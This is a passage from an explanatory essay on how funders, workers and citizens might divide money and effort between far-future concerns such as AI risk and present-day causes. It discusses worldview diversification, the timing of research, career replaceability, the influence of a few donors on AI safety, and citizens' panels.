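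A world that spent most of its income on the far future might be less grim than it sounds. In the version Greaves and Tarsney find more plausible, direct work on risk soon runs into diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to protect the future are good government, education and prosperity. In the other version they describe, most people work in laboratories that prevent disasters, live on rice and beans, and get little health care. They find this less plausible partly because people would burn out or rebel.

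How many ways there are to improve the far future matters more for the study of intelligence. Greaves and Tarsney find a fairly robust case for work on technological risks, including some indirect work such as better forecasting and better health systems in poor countries. They see promise in space settlement and in investing money for future philanthropists. They aren't convinced that faster economic growth helps, because it may only bring forward a level of wealth people would have reached anyway.

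They are very uncertain about trying to permanently improve moral values and political institutions. Enormous numbers of people have tried for thousands of years, in competing directions, and there is no clear reason why an improvement should last. Much research on the long-run future of intelligence aims at such improvements. Unless AI makes lock-in possible, the case for the marginal claim is much stronger for research on controlling dangerous AI than for the rest of the subject.

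Most decisions also have little to do with the far future. A transport minister can't spend the bus budget on AI safety, and nobody can advance a nuclear treaty through their choice of breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney consider the reply that everything affects the future slightly, since a cheaper breakfast leaves more to save and savings affect growth. They call this suggestive but inconclusive. The reply works only if the stakes are so astronomical that effects too small to measure outweigh all the visible ones.

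### Sharing a budget between moral views

Suppose a funder with £100 million is unsure whether future people count as much as present ones. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they do, and that if they do, long-run work is 10,000 times as good as anything else. If the funder maximises expected value, it will spend the whole £100 million on long-run work. It would do the same if the chance were 1%.

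Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2016 essay, *Worldview Diversification*, that a funder should put substantial resources behind each moral outlook it finds highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that implies the highest stakes. One reason is diminishing returns, since the first few million pounds for each cause probably do the most good. Another is that a funder who works in several areas will have skills and contacts ready if its opinions change.

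A weakness of the method is that someone has to decide what counts as one worldview. Concern for people now alive might get half of the budget if it counts as a single view, but two-thirds if it is split into global health and fair treatment by AI systems. The moral argument doesn't establish which is correct, so the division depends on a judgement that the funder may not have noticed making. But this arbitrariness seems less dangerous than a calculation in which a 1% chance determines the whole allocation.

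Spreading money also gives each side a reason to look for projects that both value. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for research and policy work, but not new AI tools, that would help AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Someone who cares only about people now alive can support this work, as can someone who wants poorer countries to have a say in what advanced AI does. But the call's $10–30 million is only 1–3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

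### When to do the work

Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) considers whether a year of work does more good now or later. The main reason to wait is that people can't see a danger clearly when it is still years away. Controls designed for AI in 1990 would probably have been meant for systems made of hand-written rules, and most of that work would have been useless for language models.

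Ord thought some kinds of work should come early. A field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, people who improve their skills benefit for the rest of their careers, and a field that starts to grow sooner has more people when it needs them. If a researcher spends a year recruiting two others who each work for ten years, that year has produced twenty years of work.

New researchers can contribute less if time is short. If the decisive work has to be finished by the end of 2029, two people who join at the start of 2027 can contribute a total of six years, or less if they need training. A person who expects dangerous AI within five years should therefore mostly work on current systems, while one who expects it in 2060 should build institutions and teach. Because forecasts have been so poor, the field should do some of both.

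The same reasoning applies to money. Greaves and Tarsney think it plausible that philanthropists invest too little for the distant future, because most people are impatient. At 5% a year above inflation, a £1 million fund would grow to about £11.5 million in fifty years. But a government could seize the fund, or its trustees could stop caring about its original purpose. Waiting also makes little sense if the money is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe that might happen before it is spent. Some patience may be wise when funding research on values or digital minds, unless AI is about to settle those questions for good.

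### Choosing a career

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill helped to found, announced in April 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It thought the technology might arrive by 2030. It kept its older advice on other problems available but planned to put most of its new effort into AI.

A recommendation could be reasonable for an organisation to make and still be poor advice for many of its readers. If a thousand people follow it, the last joins a much more crowded field than the first. Someone who spends three years learning narrow skills for a crisis forecast for 2029 may also find them out of date if it comes in 2045.

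A person's abilities can easily outweigh the difference between causes. Suppose an average worker does twice as much good in AI safety as in public health. Someone who would be average in AI safety but three times as effective as average in public health should choose public health.

Replaceability also matters, because an employer will usually hire somebody else if an applicant turns down the job. Suppose Maya would do 100 units of good a year in an AI safety job, and the runner-up would do 90. Maya's alternative is a hospital post that would otherwise stay empty, where she would do 40 units. The runner-up's alternative is a job where they would do 20. Together they would do 120 units a year if Maya took the AI safety job and 130 if she took the hospital post.

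| | Safety job | Hospital post | Runner-up's other job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya takes the safety job | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Maya takes the hospital post | 90 | 40 | 0 | 130 |

Maya does more good at the hospital, even though the safety job looks more than twice as valuable. If the runner-up would manage only 60 units in the safety job, the second total falls to 100, and Maya should take the safety job. An applicant can't know these numbers, but an employer can often say how strong the other candidates are. For the same reason, a real shortage of people strengthens the case for joining a field.

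AI research may be short of some skills that computer scientists don't have. Only 1.1% of the safety papers in Silva's count studied people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people would provide valuable evidence, but said they lacked the time, money and participants to do them. Technical researchers valued this kind of work less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through one conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers elsewhere may be less interested.

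An anthropologist or a psychologist might therefore add more than another programmer, if someone will pay for the study. The Tudor historian from step 5 doesn't need to retrain as an engineer either. It would be much easier for her to change her research question and spend a year on how courtiers controlled access to a king, a problem that anyone designing oversight of powerful AI companies would recognise.

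### When a few donors set the agenda

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace how AI safety grew through online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, often with money from a few wealthy donors. They argue that this produced a close community whose members share assumptions about which dangers matter, and whose influence on policy has grown faster than its openness to outsiders. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values AI should serve.

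Recent growth makes the objection more pressing. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new adviser at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At the higher figure, one person would direct as much money as Humanity AI spends in an average year, based on their opinion of which ideas are promising.

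The marginal claim could still be true, but agreement within the field isn't independent evidence for it. Many of the people who estimate the risk, or the value of reducing it, have received money from donors who had already accepted the conclusion.

Donors' money hasn't made researchers all agree, though. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute received grants from Open Philanthropy, and it published a paper in which Greaves and Tarsney warn that a broad longtermist label may lead funders to overrate "hopelessly intractable" projects. Thorstad also wrote some of his attacks on longtermist arithmetic while he worked there. Researchers can publish answers that donors dislike, but the bigger danger is probably that questions no funder is interested in may never be studied.

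Putting present-day harms first wouldn't make research funders accountable to the public. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI also spend private fortunes, and voters can't remove their trustees. Companies have the most influence on the agenda because they decide which systems exist and who may examine them.

Public money would help, especially if governments gave it through bodies that include critics of the field and people whom AI systems have harmed. Private donors could also help by paying outsiders to check their main assumptions and publishing the results. These measures cost little compared with the sums now involved. Lazar and Nelson's objection is therefore a strong reason to change who decides, but a much weaker reason to stop the research.

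### What citizens can do

Most people will never run a foundation or choose between research careers, but they have some influence over how others spend money. One vote rarely changes a result, and research policy decides few elections. A voter can do more by asking a representative about something specific, such as whether the government has its own experts to test advanced AI, or whether a person can appeal against an automated benefits decision.

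If someone gives £500 a year to a project that a large funder would have paid for anyway, the gift mostly frees that funder's money for its next choice. Small donors may therefore do more good by funding work that large funders can't or won't support, such as journalism about AI companies, campaigns for a change in the law, and research that criticises the large funders. A thousand people giving £500 each can pay for several investigators who don't depend on any one donor. A donor who cares most about saving lives can also buy bed nets, which have much better evidence that they work.

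Citizens can also take part in decisions directly. In November 2023, while Britain held its summit on AI safety, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together a People's Panel of 11 members of the public. They attended events around the summit, listened to experts and wrote recommendations. Eleven people can't represent a country, and the government had no duty to follow their advice. Larger assemblies have had more effect when politicians promised a response in advance, as in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum in 2018.

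An assembly could hear from welfare claimants, AI researchers, doctors and historians, and then say how to divide a fixed sum between the causes, a question the surveys left out. People in the far future still couldn't take part. Wales has tried to represent them through a 2015 law that created a commissioner for future generations and requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise those bodies and review their work but can't overrule them, so people living in Wales today still decide.
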